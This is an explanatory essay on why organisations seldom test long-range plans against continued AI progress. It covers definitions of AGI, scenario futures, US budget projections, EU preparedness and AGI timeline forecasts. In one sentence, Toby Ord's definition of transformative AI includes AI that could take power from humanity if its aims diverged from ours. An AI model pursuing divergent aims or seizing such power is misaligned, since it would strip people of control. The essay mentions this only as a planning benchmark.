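# Why organisations rarely plan for continued AI progress, and how to plan when the timing of AGI is uncertain

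## What does it mean to plan for continued AI progress?

Planning for continued AI progress means checking an organisation's long-range commitments, such as its buildings, permanent staff and borrowing, against AI more capable than the systems on sale today. Few organisations seem to do this. Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, discussed the problem in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, in the summer of 2024. He talks to many people in industry, universities and government, and he found that very few of their organisations were seriously allowing for further improvement in AI, even though their plans often covered a decade or more. The same organisations plan for recessions, election results and natural disasters, which they also cannot predict.

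Mollick was reporting an impression from conversations rather than a count. Others had made similar complaints earlier. *Asking Better Questions* (Dardaman and Gupta, 2023) described teachers, public servants and heads of multinational companies who had to write policy after each advance in AI, with no warning of the next one. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) warned professional futurists against narrow assumptions about AI and noted that few explorations of very advanced AI had used their field's rigorous methods.

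### Adopting AI, forecasting AI and testing a plan

To test a plan against better AI, planners list the plan's assumptions, ask which would fail if AI became much more capable within the plan's lifetime, and decide what they would do in that case. This differs from adoption, which is what organisations usually mean by an AI strategy and which involves buying licences, training staff and writing rules for the use of existing systems. It also differs from forecasting what AI will be able to do and by when. Planners can run the test without believing any particular forecast.

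*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) clearly distinguishes forecasting from testing. It recommends asking how to prepare for a range of AI futures, which makes the accuracy of the prediction less important. It also recommends adding AI scenarios, including fast ones, to the contingencies for which government agencies prepare responses. Dardaman and Gupta had hoped that better forecasts would help leaders decide where to put money and people. Forecasts can do that, but only if somebody uses them to make the decisions in the plan.

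Suppose a university with 20,000 students adopts a ten-year plan to grow to 24,000. At one lecturer for every twenty students, it needs 200 more lecturers, whom it intends to hire permanently. In the fourth year it will open a teaching block with a 600-seat lecture theatre, funded by a thirty-year loan. The plan also has a good chapter on AI, under which every student gets access to a chatbot, every lecturer gets training, and a committee writes rules on using AI in essays. The planning office even circulates a summary of expert forecasts.

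The university can do all of that without revisiting its figures of 24,000 students, 200 posts and 600 seats. Testing the plan means re-examining those figures, even if they end up unchanged. If an AI tutor can teach first-year statistics as well as a lecturer by the sixth year, how many of the 200 posts would the university still want to fill? If law firms and accountants take on fewer graduates, will 4,000 more young people pay to study? The answers may lead to modest changes, such as hiring in stages or building a flat floor with movable walls instead of a raked theatre. They may lead to no change if the planners consider the questions carefully and conclude that students will still want lecturers in a room.

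### AGI, transformative AI and AI timelines

Much of the discussion of future AI concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive work, but definitions vary. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined it in 2018 as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2024 Mollick described AGI as AI that outperforms humans at every task. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published on One Useful Thing in autumn 2026, he requires only that the system be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most whole jobs. He used it to judge Claude Fable 5.2, then the newest model from the AI company Anthropic, to be "almost" AGI. A planner who read both posts and missed the change of definition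 would overestimate how far the technology had come.

Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change society on a large scale. The term describes AI's effects, whereas AGI describes its abilities. Toby Ord, a philosopher and senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, prefers to plan around transformative AI. His March 2026 essay for Forethought, *Broad Timelines*, gives examples of the scale he has in mind: AI that could take power from humanity if its aims diverged from ours, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the world's rate of technological progress. He chooses this point because plans that come to fruition after it are likely to be seriously disrupted, so for many purposes it works as a deadline.

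AI timelines are estimates of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. A timeline is best expressed as a probability distribution, which shows how likely arrival is in each year, because a single date doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. Many forecasters give ranges that run from the next few years to several decades.

These terms have no sharp boundaries, but Ord uses an analogy to explain why they can still guide a plan. Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to the clear air above it. Hikers climbing the mountain notice a faint haze, which slowly thickens until they can see less than ten metres ahead. Later it thins, until they all agree that they are above the cloud. No single step took them into the cloud, but they still had good reason to discuss it before the climb, because they needed to pack rope for the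 stretch with poor visibility and cameras for the view from the top.

The hiking image overstates how much control planners have. Hikers set their own pace and can turn back, but a university or a ministry has no say over how fast AI companies advance.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two prominent sceptics of near-term AGI, reject the idea of AGI as a threshold altogether. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay in AI as Normal Technology, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a true milestone because nobody could miss the explosion and its effects were immediate. They expect AGI to have neither an obvious arrival nor immediate effects. Definitions based on effects, like OpenAI's, describe the state of the world, so a laboratory cannot check whether a system meets them by testing it. A system that meets a definition based on test scores may still be of little use at work.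 Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could identify AGI only in retrospect, and that a company's announcement of it should not change how businesses plan.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an announcement of AGI would be a poor signal to act on, because AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make one. But Ord uses AGI for planning, as his hikers use the cloud to decide what to pack, and a vague threshold is good enough for that. The university must decide soon whether to fix 600 seats to a sloping floor for thirty years. To decide, it needs a view on whether AI could plausibly rival its lecturers in that time, but it doesn't need to know exactly when.

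Ord adds that the concepts become less useful near the boundary, and says this was already starting to happen in March 2026. He mentions an article in *Nature* the month before which argued that existing systems should count as AGI; he would set the bar higher but thinks the matter debatable. The term has since become less clear. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the launch of the model GPT-6 Astra in September, and then welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Siegler took this for marketing. A day later Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, denied that Astra proved AGI had arrived, but argued that a system could make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete before it met everyone's definition. For an organisation planning now, "AGI" is therefore becoming a weaker guide than it was in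 2024. Transformative AI is still far enough beyond current systems to plan by, and so are specific abilities, such as teaching a first-year course unaided.

### Four futures

In his book *Co-Intelligence* (2024), Mollick describes four possible futures: a plateau, in which AI stays about as good as it is; linear growth, with gains of similar size each year; exponential growth, with gains that compound; and AGI. NAB Amplify, a website of the American broadcasters' association, reported that he called a plateau the least likely of the four in a video for Big Think. Knowledge at Wharton, his school's magazine, reported that he considered linear and exponential growth the most likely. He still advises planning for all four rather than settling on one official future.

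The list mixes rates of progress (plateau, linear and exponential) with a level of capability (AGI), which linear or exponential growth might or might not reach. AGI is also not an obvious place for progress to stop. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on what might follow AGI, suggests with low confidence that progress is more likely to level off before human level, or pass fairly smoothly beyond it, than to stall exactly there.

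Linear and exponential growth are easy to confuse at the start. In 2024 Mollick put the doubling time of AI capability at five to nine months, against 24 to 26 months for computer chips. Suppose today's level is 1. If capability grows linearly, adding 1 every nine months, it reaches about 2.3 after a year. If it doubles every nine months, the slow end of Mollick's range, it reaches about 2.5. Few organisations could tell these apart from their own experience. After ten years, the linear path reaches about 14 and the exponential path about 10,000. Capability has no agreed unit, so these numbers only illustrate how the paths diverge. Still, planners who check their plan only against next year's AI have in effect tested it against neither path, because the two diverge mainly in later years.

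An organisation that doubts AGI still needs a plan for AI. Planning is hardest to justify if progress plateaus, but Mollick argues that most organisations have barely begun to build existing systems into their work. He thought that if development of the underlying models had stopped in 2024, connecting them to tools and fitting them to industries would still have brought ten more years of disruption.

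Narayanan and Kapoor, who share little of the excitement about AGI, explain why AI may spread slowly. A new general-purpose technology needs useful products, trained workers, reorganised workplaces, and laws and norms that allow its use. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread through society for such reasons, and they expect the same of AI. If they are right, a ten-year plan adopted today would end while present systems were still spreading. That slow pace would give an organisation time to adjust as it goes, though it is less reassuring about a thirty-year loan.

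There are also reasons to doubt that progress will stop. Mollick draws on his early research into Moore's law, the observation that the density of components on a chip doubles about every two years. A whole industry was working towards the next doubling, so when one chip technology failed, it found another. He expects the pursuit of AGI to sustain progress in the same way, even if AGI proves unattainable. One success is weak evidence for a general rule, and the argument also depends on investors continuing to pay. But the plateau that some people predicted in 2024 did not begin then, and even Narayanan and Kapoor, who dispute the idea of a sudden threshold, expect capabilities to keep increasing.

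For the university, each future raises a different question.

| Future | AI at the end of the ten-year plan | What the university has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Today's systems, at work in most offices and courses | Which exams, office posts and graduate jobs survive full use of present tools |
| Linear growth | Better by a similar step each year | How often to review the hiring of lecturers |
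| Exponential growth | Far beyond today's, after early years that looked ordinary | Which commitments it could not undo within a year or two |
| AGI | A match for humans at most cognitive work | What students would come for, and who repays the loan if they stay away |

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Planners know how to handle many unknowns, but AI progress is a different kind of unknown from most of these. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Under risk, people do not know what will happen but can calculate the odds. For example, no household knows whether its water pipes will burst this winter, but insurers have records of a great many homes and can set a price. Under uncertainty, there is no sound basis for calculating the odds. A woman who opens the first café in a village knows how cafés make money and what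 success and failure would look like, but she has no record of similar cases from which to work out her chances, so she has to use her judgement.

Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the causal model (what leads to what) or the value of the outcomes. A family choosing a school for a small child can face this if the parents and grandparents disagree about which occupations will pay well in twenty years, what makes an occupation last, and whether good pay is what they should want for the child.

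AI progress fits this description closely. On the probabilities, Ord is willing to draw a curve for when transformative AI will arrive, while Mollick, in a Big Think video quoted by NAB Amplify, did not think anyone could assign a probability to AI going badly wrong. On the causal model, Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's effects arrive as fast as organisations and laws change, while others expect AI to speed up AI research, which would make past rates of change a poor guide. People can also disagree about value. Members of one university senate could differ over whether a cheap degree taught mostly by AI was a success or the end of the university.

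Ord calls the timing "deeply uncertain" even though he puts numbers on it. The two are compatible because one person can hold a probability distribution, however broad, but a governing board of twenty people will hold twenty of them and has no accepted way to decide whose is right. Its finance committee can use past experience to estimate the cost of a rise in interest rates and add it to the budget. If the committee asks for the chance that AI halves student numbers within ten years, any figure it enters will depend mostly on who took part in the discussion.

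## Do organisations leave AI progress out of their long-range plans?

Organisations don't entirely leave AI progress out of their long-range plans. The US government's main long-range budget projections include AI as a small, steady boost to growth, and a European Union action plan on AI mentions AGI by name. Both contain little about how far more capable systems would affect pensions, payrolls or schools. The evidence on companies and universities is thinner and consists largely of impressions such as Mollick's.

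### A tenth of a percentage point

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the non-partisan agency that supplies the US Congress with budget and economic estimates, projects federal debt thirty years ahead. That is further than most organisations plan, so its treatment of AI is a good test of Mollick's claim. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) report in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that CBO assumes AI will add 0.1 percentage point a year to the growth of total factor productivity in non-farm businesses over the coming decade. Total factor productivity is the part of output that more workers and more equipment cannot account for. CBO has published no figure for AI for the two decades after that.

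The Washington think tank AEI gives the same figure of 0.1 point a year for 2026 to 2036. Fortune (2026) reports that CBO expects output in 2036 to be 1% higher than it would have been without AI, which is about what an extra 0.1 point a year adds up to over ten years. CBO (2026) projects a deficit of $3.1 trillion in 2036, or 6.7% of gross domestic product (GDP), in its summary of the February 2026 outlook. That implies an economy of about $46 trillion, with AI contributing some $460 billion. This is a lot of money but a slight change to the outlook, because CBO expects total factor productivity to grow by an average of 1.1% a year over the next three decades anyway.

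CBO links the gain to the spread of AI. Its February summary lists faster productivity growth "as generative artificial intelligence (AI) is more widely adopted" among the forces acting on the economy. In a shorter forecast the month before, CBO (2026) also said the adoption of generative AI would support growth in 2027 and 2028. CBO doesn't mention further improvement in AI systems in either passage. An economist would expect roughly this pattern, a decade of modest gains, if AI reached a plateau and existing tools continued to spread, so the 0.1 point does not show that CBO has allowed for progress beyond a plateau.

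CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), the short version of the outlook, does not mention AI. It shows the economy's potential output growing by 2.1% a year until 2030 and by 1.8% a year from 2031 to 2036, because output per worker grows more slowly in the later years. Unemployment returns to its normal rate of 4.2% in 2032, and the share of adults in the labour force falls by about half a percentage point as the population changes. A planner who expected AI to keep improving would look for its effects in the later years, when compounding gains would be largest, but those are the years in which CBO projects slower growth.

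CBO has a good reason for choosing a modest number. It says in its January forecast that it aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law. Such a projection can leave out a large but less likely change without being wrong. If nine out of ten economists estimate that AI will add 0.1 point to growth each year and the tenth estimates 5, the median is 0.1, though the mean is about 0.6. Congress needs a central figure so that it can cost every bill against the same baseline. The tenth estimate would be more useful to a committee that wanted to know whether a pension scheme could survive a much faster transformation.

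CBO publishes ranges around its central figures. It estimates a two-thirds chance that growth in nominal GDP, which includes inflation, will average between 2.7% and 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. Some economists take seriously outcomes well outside that range. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths to 2030. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. On the extreme path, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the economy grows by 15% a year. If growth were 4% for six years and then 15% for six, it would average more than 9%, nearly double the top of CBO's range.

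The Anthropic Institute, which published that paper, belongs to an AI company that gains if people believe AI will be powerful. Still, the two documents do not contradict each other, because CBO's band leaves a one-in-three chance that the outcome will fall outside it. But the band covers only growth rates, so a legislator can learn from it that the economy might grow unusually fast, and not who would still have a job.

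Other critics think forecasters already give AI too much credit. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), objects that growth projections increasingly treat the gains from AI as real based on one statistic, US labour productivity. It has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022, against 1.3% from 2013 to 2019, but CSIS considers the data too thin to settle whether AI is transforming the economy. Dynan and colleagues also note that output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, through the arrival of several major technologies, so AI may only replace the boost that older inventions used to give. These are reasonable grounds for keeping the baseline forecast low, but planners still need to ask how much faster growth would affect the budget.

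### Faster growth in CBO's alternative scenarios

The US Congressional Budget Office's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios for the Economy and the Budget*, published in May 2025, reran the agency's thirty-year projections under eight sets of assumptions. Six varied economic conditions and two varied the budget. The baseline forecast was for federal debt held by the public to rise from 100% of GDP in 2025 to 156% in 2055. In *One way to ease the U.S. debt crisis?*, Fox highlighted the cases where productivity grew faster or slower than the baseline average of 1% a year, and noted how much they changed the debt.

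The Irish Times column *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) called the favourable case CBO's "upbeat AI scenario". CBO's abstract covers only economic and budgetary conditions and doesn't mention any technology. This difference is important because the cause of a productivity boom matters almost as much for a budget as its size, even though AI is the obvious candidate.

Dynan and colleagues, who adapt CBO's method for their own AI scenarios, explain what happens in the method when productivity grows half a percentage point a year faster than expected. Tax revenue rises with incomes, but after three decades it is higher by only 0.14% of GDP. Spending has a much larger effect on the budget. Social Security, the federal pension programme, ties each new retiree's first pension to wages, but afterwards raises it only with prices. A teacher who retires in 2030 on $2,000 a month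 would still receive the equivalent of $2,000 in 2050, however much wages had risen. Pension spending therefore grows more slowly than the economy.

CBO's assumptions also limit other spending. In the alternative scenarios, it left spending on Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, unchanged for the first ten years. It also assumed that faster growth would not raise discretionary spending, which Congress votes each year for purposes such as defence, transport and education. The existing debt stays the same in dollars while the economy grows, so it shrinks relative to the economy. Interest rates rise by roughly as much as productivity growth does, which cancels part of this improvement. Dynan and colleagues assume less restraint on discretionary spending than CBO did, and still find that the extra half point would offset about half of the rise in debt that CBO now projects over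 thirty years.

Most of that relief comes from public spending growing more slowly than private incomes, which Congress may not allow. For decades, lawmakers have generally kept revenue, and spending outside the largest benefit programmes, roughly steady as a share of GDP. If the economy boomed and retirees felt left behind, Congress could easily spend the windfall. The scenario is sound as a projection of current law, which is what CBO produces, but a plan for AI progress would also have to consider how voters and lawmakers might respond to it.

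A scenario built on productivity alone also leaves out what AI might do to jobs. CBO offers a public workbook that lets users build further scenarios by changing productivity growth, labour force growth, interest rates and inflation. Someone worried about AI could combine rapid productivity growth with a shrinking labour force. But users cannot change how income is divided between wages and profits. If AI moved a large share of national income from employees to company owners, the tax system would collect different amounts from different people.

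The Budget Lab at Yale University has run a fuller version of this test. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports that the lab's baseline, without an AI surge, puts debt at 118% of GDP. With a surge, and with government support for displaced workers similar to the average retirement benefit of $42,000, debt is 112% of GDP, only six points lower. Martha Gimbel, the lab's executive director, warned that looking only at productivity growth "can give you an overly rosy view". The exercise shows that economists can run such a test with ordinary budget models.

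CBO's more recent tests appear in *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026). In all four scenarios, deficits are larger than in the baseline, by $166 billion to $379 billion over ten years. Even the largest increase is less than 2% of the $24.4 trillion in projected deficits, far smaller than the changes that a transformation of the economy would cause. CBO released the data for its latest long-term outlook without the accompanying report, according to its web page *Outlook for the Budget and the Economy*. Readers therefore have no published AI figure to help them work out what the data assume about AI in the 2040s.

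### Congress and the White House

Congress and the president decide what the government should do about AI, and CBO's reports make no recommendations. Douglas Elmendorf, who directed CBO from 2009 to 2015 and is one of the economists behind the AI budget scenarios, has seen no sign of Congress grappling with AI's effect on taxes and spending, according to the news service The Center Square. Lawmakers were debating AI safety and national security when he said this.

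Elmendorf knows better than most people what Congress asks of its budget office, but he was giving his impression of a legislature with 535 voting members, and he had just published a paper arguing that the subject deserved attention. There is at least a little evidence that some members are curious. According to CBO's website, members have asked what might make deficits and debt lower than projected over the next ten years, and the director's answers covered economic growth. It isn't clear from the website's short summary whether those conversations included AI.

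The White House, by contrast, is counting on AI. The Irish Times column says its economic team expects deregulation and an AI productivity boom to bring higher growth, lower inflation and falling debt. AEI puts the administration's growth forecast at 3.0% a year, compared with CBO's 1.8%. The faster rate would make the economy about 12% larger after ten years. AI accounts for an unknown part of that difference, since the administration also expects a great deal from its other policies.

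A government that cuts taxes today because it expects an AI boom to replace the lost revenue has included AI in its plans, but its budget still depends on a single future, just as a budget that ignores AI does. To test the plan, officials would need to work out what happens if the boom arrives late, or if it arrives on time but the profits go to people and companies that pay little tax.

### The European Union

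The best evidence from Europe concerns what governments have written about AI itself. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) assessed the EU's preparedness for AGI in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a report for the research institute RAND Europe and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They define AGI as AI systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work, which is close to OpenAI's definition but leaves out physical labour. They think AGI could plausibly arrive early enough that European governments should treat it as a serious planning scenario.

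European leaders have noticed how fast AI is improving. Negele and colleagues quote a 2025 speech by Ursula von der Leyen, President of the EU's executive, the European Commission. When governments negotiated the EU's current budget, she recalled, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She now expected it the following year. That budget runs from 2021 to 2027, so by her account an assumption about AI had become outdated before the seven-year plan ended. "Human reasoning" is a loose target, and others would dispute her new date, but she had compared an old assumption about AI with the current evidence, which few budgets prompt anyone to do. In its AI Continent Action Plan, the Commission goes further and anticipates that the next generation of models could be a leap towards AGI.

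A strategy can mention AGI and still do little to prepare for it. Negele and colleagues conclude that Europe is not adequately prepared. They find that European and national institutions have limited ability to follow developments at the frontier of AI. European AI companies trail the leaders by six to twelve months, and Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Negele and colleagues also assess whether existing strategies are coherent, properly funded and connected to the work of other institutions. They conclude that EU strategies are becoming more ambitious but lack the integration that AGI would require, and that member states' responses are fragmented. They recommend that the Commission's president order a report on AGI preparedness, modelled partly on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness.

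Much of this assessment measures how strong Europe is in AI, not whether its plans allow for AI progress. A country can check how AGI would affect its pension system whether or not it has any AI companies. The findings on awareness and integration are more relevant to planning. If a government expects a leap towards AGI in its AI action plan, but assumes in its schools budget and income tax forecast that working life will go on as before, it is aware of AI progress but has not planned for it.

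Negele and colleagues' method limits how widely their conclusion applies. They reviewed about 300 articles, reports and analyses, which they found through keyword searches and bibliographies between July and November 2025. They gave priority to sources that directly addressed AGI timelines, the geopolitical effects of AGI or Europe's preparedness. This suited their purpose, but it probably favoured writers who already take AGI seriously. They also restricted the core review to publications in English, although most of the 27 EU member states plan in other languages. They could easily have missed a Polish hospital plan that allowed for far better diagnostic AI. Their conclusion is therefore an informed judgement about European AI policy rather than a count of European plans. It also doesn't cover Britain, whose government has published scenarios of AI progress.

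### Companies and universities

Outsiders can rarely read a company's ten-year plan, so evidence about companies has to come from the people who write the plans, such as those Mollick talked to. Organisations that talk to a well-known writer on AI are presumably more interested in the subject than most, which makes their neglect of further progress more striking. AI has improved for two more years since he wrote, and some boards may have changed their plans.

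Surveys of directors and executives could replace this impression with numbers, provided the questions covered long-range plans. Questions about AI budgets, staff training or chatbot use measure how far an organisation has adopted AI, not whether it plans for further progress. The university with the ten-year growth plan would score very well on them, even though it has not re-examined its permanent posts or its loan. A small law firm that uses no AI would score badly, even if it signs only short leases because its partners suspect they will need half as many desks in five years.

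A more useful survey would ask organisations which of their commitments of ten years or more they had reviewed for a future with much more capable AI, and what they then changed or decided to keep. It should also ask for an example, since most executives would be reluctant to admit that nobody had done such a review.

People's expectations are easier to survey than organisations' plans. Korinek and colleagues surveyed US adults about AI and found that views varied widely. The median respondent's answers fitted the middle of the researchers' three scenarios, in which employment in cognitive work falls by 4% by 2030. If managers have similar views to other adults, many may be working to plans that assume less change than they themselves expect. The survey cannot confirm this, because it did not examine employers' plans.

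The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on the type of organisation. It is strongest for the US budget, where the figures are public, but it supports a narrower claim than Mollick's. CBO includes AI at a low rate for the first ten of thirty years, and has tested a faster-growth scenario that leaves out the job losses that might come with it. The evidence on Congress comes from one well-placed observer. The European review provides persuasive evidence about AI strategy, but much less about the other things governments plan. For companies and universities, the gap is plausible, but the evidence is too weak to put a percentage on it. Mollick's account does not cover charities and funders.

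## What can a planner learn from forecasts of AGI?

A planner can use forecasts of AGI to estimate roughly how likely very capable AI is to arrive during the life of a plan, but not to pick a single year to plan around. For a ten-year plan that ends in January 2037, the best-known forecasts imply chances from under 40% to over 75%. They differ partly because they define AGI differently and partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving.

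### The main forecasts

The detailed forecasts with the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Two of its milestones matter most here. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists once an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI", a strict version of AGI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

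On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the superhuman researcher would probably arrive during 2027. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029 at only 50%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with moving the forecasts earlier but put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

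These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. AI Futures Project said in August that its figures describe progress as fast as is technically feasible, so a planner has to account separately for governments or companies slowing it down. Suppose a planner accepts a 50% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 if nobody intervenes, and a 20% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past that date. The planner's overall estimate is then 40%.

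Most other forecasters expect AGI to take longer. In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He therefore thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it arrives by 2029 and the same chance that it takes more than a century.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, requiring AI to do better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050. Together, the two answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), though multiplying the medians of two questions gives only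 a rough figure. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-range questions, gave a median of 2047 on the same assumption.

In late July 2026, the pooled predictions of members of the website Metaculus were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Metaculus needs criteria that somebody can check, and the ones it uses set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI.

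The research group AI Impacts surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2023. Their median forecast for when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. Their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Some of the 69-year gap may be the time needed to put the machines to work, but the wording of the question evidently matters a great deal.

Heads of AI companies tend to give early dates. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* describes how the estimates of Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, have changed. In December 2025 he said AGI could be five to ten years away, and within a year he expected it in 2028 or 2029. He also acknowledged that he intended some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. A planner should therefore read his forecast as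 partly an attempt to persuade.

### The peak, the median and the tail

A single year is a poor summary of the probability distribution that Kokotajlo published before the November update. Ord reports that the most likely year for top-expert-dominating AI was 2028, but Kokotajlo put the chance of arrival by then at only 27%. The median, the year by which arrival is as likely as not, was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

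The peak comes before the median because the distribution is skewed. AI could arrive at most a year or two before 2028 but many decades after it, so the curve rises steeply and falls slowly. Ord divides the same forecast by US presidential term: 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% after that. On Kokotajlo's forecast, a government that prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong term.

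The mean date is even less useful. If the latest 24% of arrival dates averaged 2060, the mean of the whole distribution would be about 2038. If they averaged 2100, it would be about 2047. Nobody knows much about AI at the end of the century, but a guess about it moves the mean by almost a decade without changing the median.

Readers easily confuse these figures. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research and quickly becomes superhuman. Many media outlets treated the title as a prediction of the date. The team later added a note that 2027 had been the year it considered most likely, and that its median estimates were somewhat later.

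### The chance of arrival within a ten-year plan

A planner needs the chance that AGI will arrive before the plan ends, which is the sum of the probabilities for every year until then. Kokotajlo's earlier forecast gives 28%, 35% and 13% for the first three presidential terms, which add up to 76% by January 2037. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI at about one in five within five years of March 2026, and at one half by 2038. A straight line between those points gives roughly 45% by January 2037. For the other forecasts, the published medians show only whether the chance by a given date is above or below 50%.

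| Forecast | What has to arrive | Chance by January 2037 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 76% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A "first general AI system" that meets the site's criteria | Above 50% |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that transforms society | About 45% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | Below 50% |
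| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Below 40% |

Kokotajlo's current figure is probably higher than 76%, because even the most cautious member of his team now gives at least a 35% chance before 2028.

The rows describe different events, so averaging them would be a mistake. RAND's review of AGI forecasting, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, distinguishes three dates: when a capability first exists, when products and workplaces use it, and when it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The university with the ten-year growth plan needs more than one of these dates, because its need for lecturers depends on when students can use a good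 AI tutor, while demand for its degrees depends on when employers start hiring fewer graduates.

How much the disagreement between forecasts matters also depends on the length of the commitment. Over ten years, the forecasts differ enough to affect a decision about permanent posts. The university's thirty-year loan would run from about 2030 to 2060, and even the most cautious forecast in the table implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. All the forecasts therefore imply a substantial chance that AGI, as each forecaster defines it, arrives before the last repayment.

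### METR's task horizon

Forecasters who expect AGI soon rely heavily on measurements by METR, a research non-profit. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI systems to work out each system's "task horizon". A system with a task horizon of one hour succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons longer than that.

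From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's January figures gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, although METR later corrected the values for recent models downwards by up to a fifth. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

Small differences in doubling time soon become large differences in the forecast. Starting from 16 hours, a horizon that doubles every seven months reaches about 170 hours after two years, or a month of full-time work. If it doubles every four months, it reaches about 1,000 hours in the same period, or half a working year. If it doubles every 89 days, it reaches about 4,700 hours, or more than two working years.

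The measure has serious limits even if the trend continues. Few employers would give a month-long project to a system that fails half the time. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also objects that tests favour tidy tasks, because a computer has to be able to mark the answers. He compares the forecasts with figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work, which is much messier. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied.

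Naam's evidence is more relevant to an employer because it concerns real work. But it covers only a few months, and he had little data from Anthropic, which has not published the same detail.

People's impressions of AI's usefulness are a poor substitute for measurement. In a METR trial with AI tools from early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. A later METR study found that AI sped programmers up by 4% to 20%. METR thought this was an underestimate because people who valued AI highly were less likely to take part.

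### From a measurement to a date

In August, AI Futures Project conceded that METR's horizon had a large weakness as a basis for forecasting, because nobody knows how long a horizon a system needs before it can replace a company's programmers. The group now gives more weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the simplest version of the model assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate.

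Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift is 2 and that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. He judged that once uplift reaches 20, a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. To get there, uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from August 2026, the company would reach that point around May 2028.

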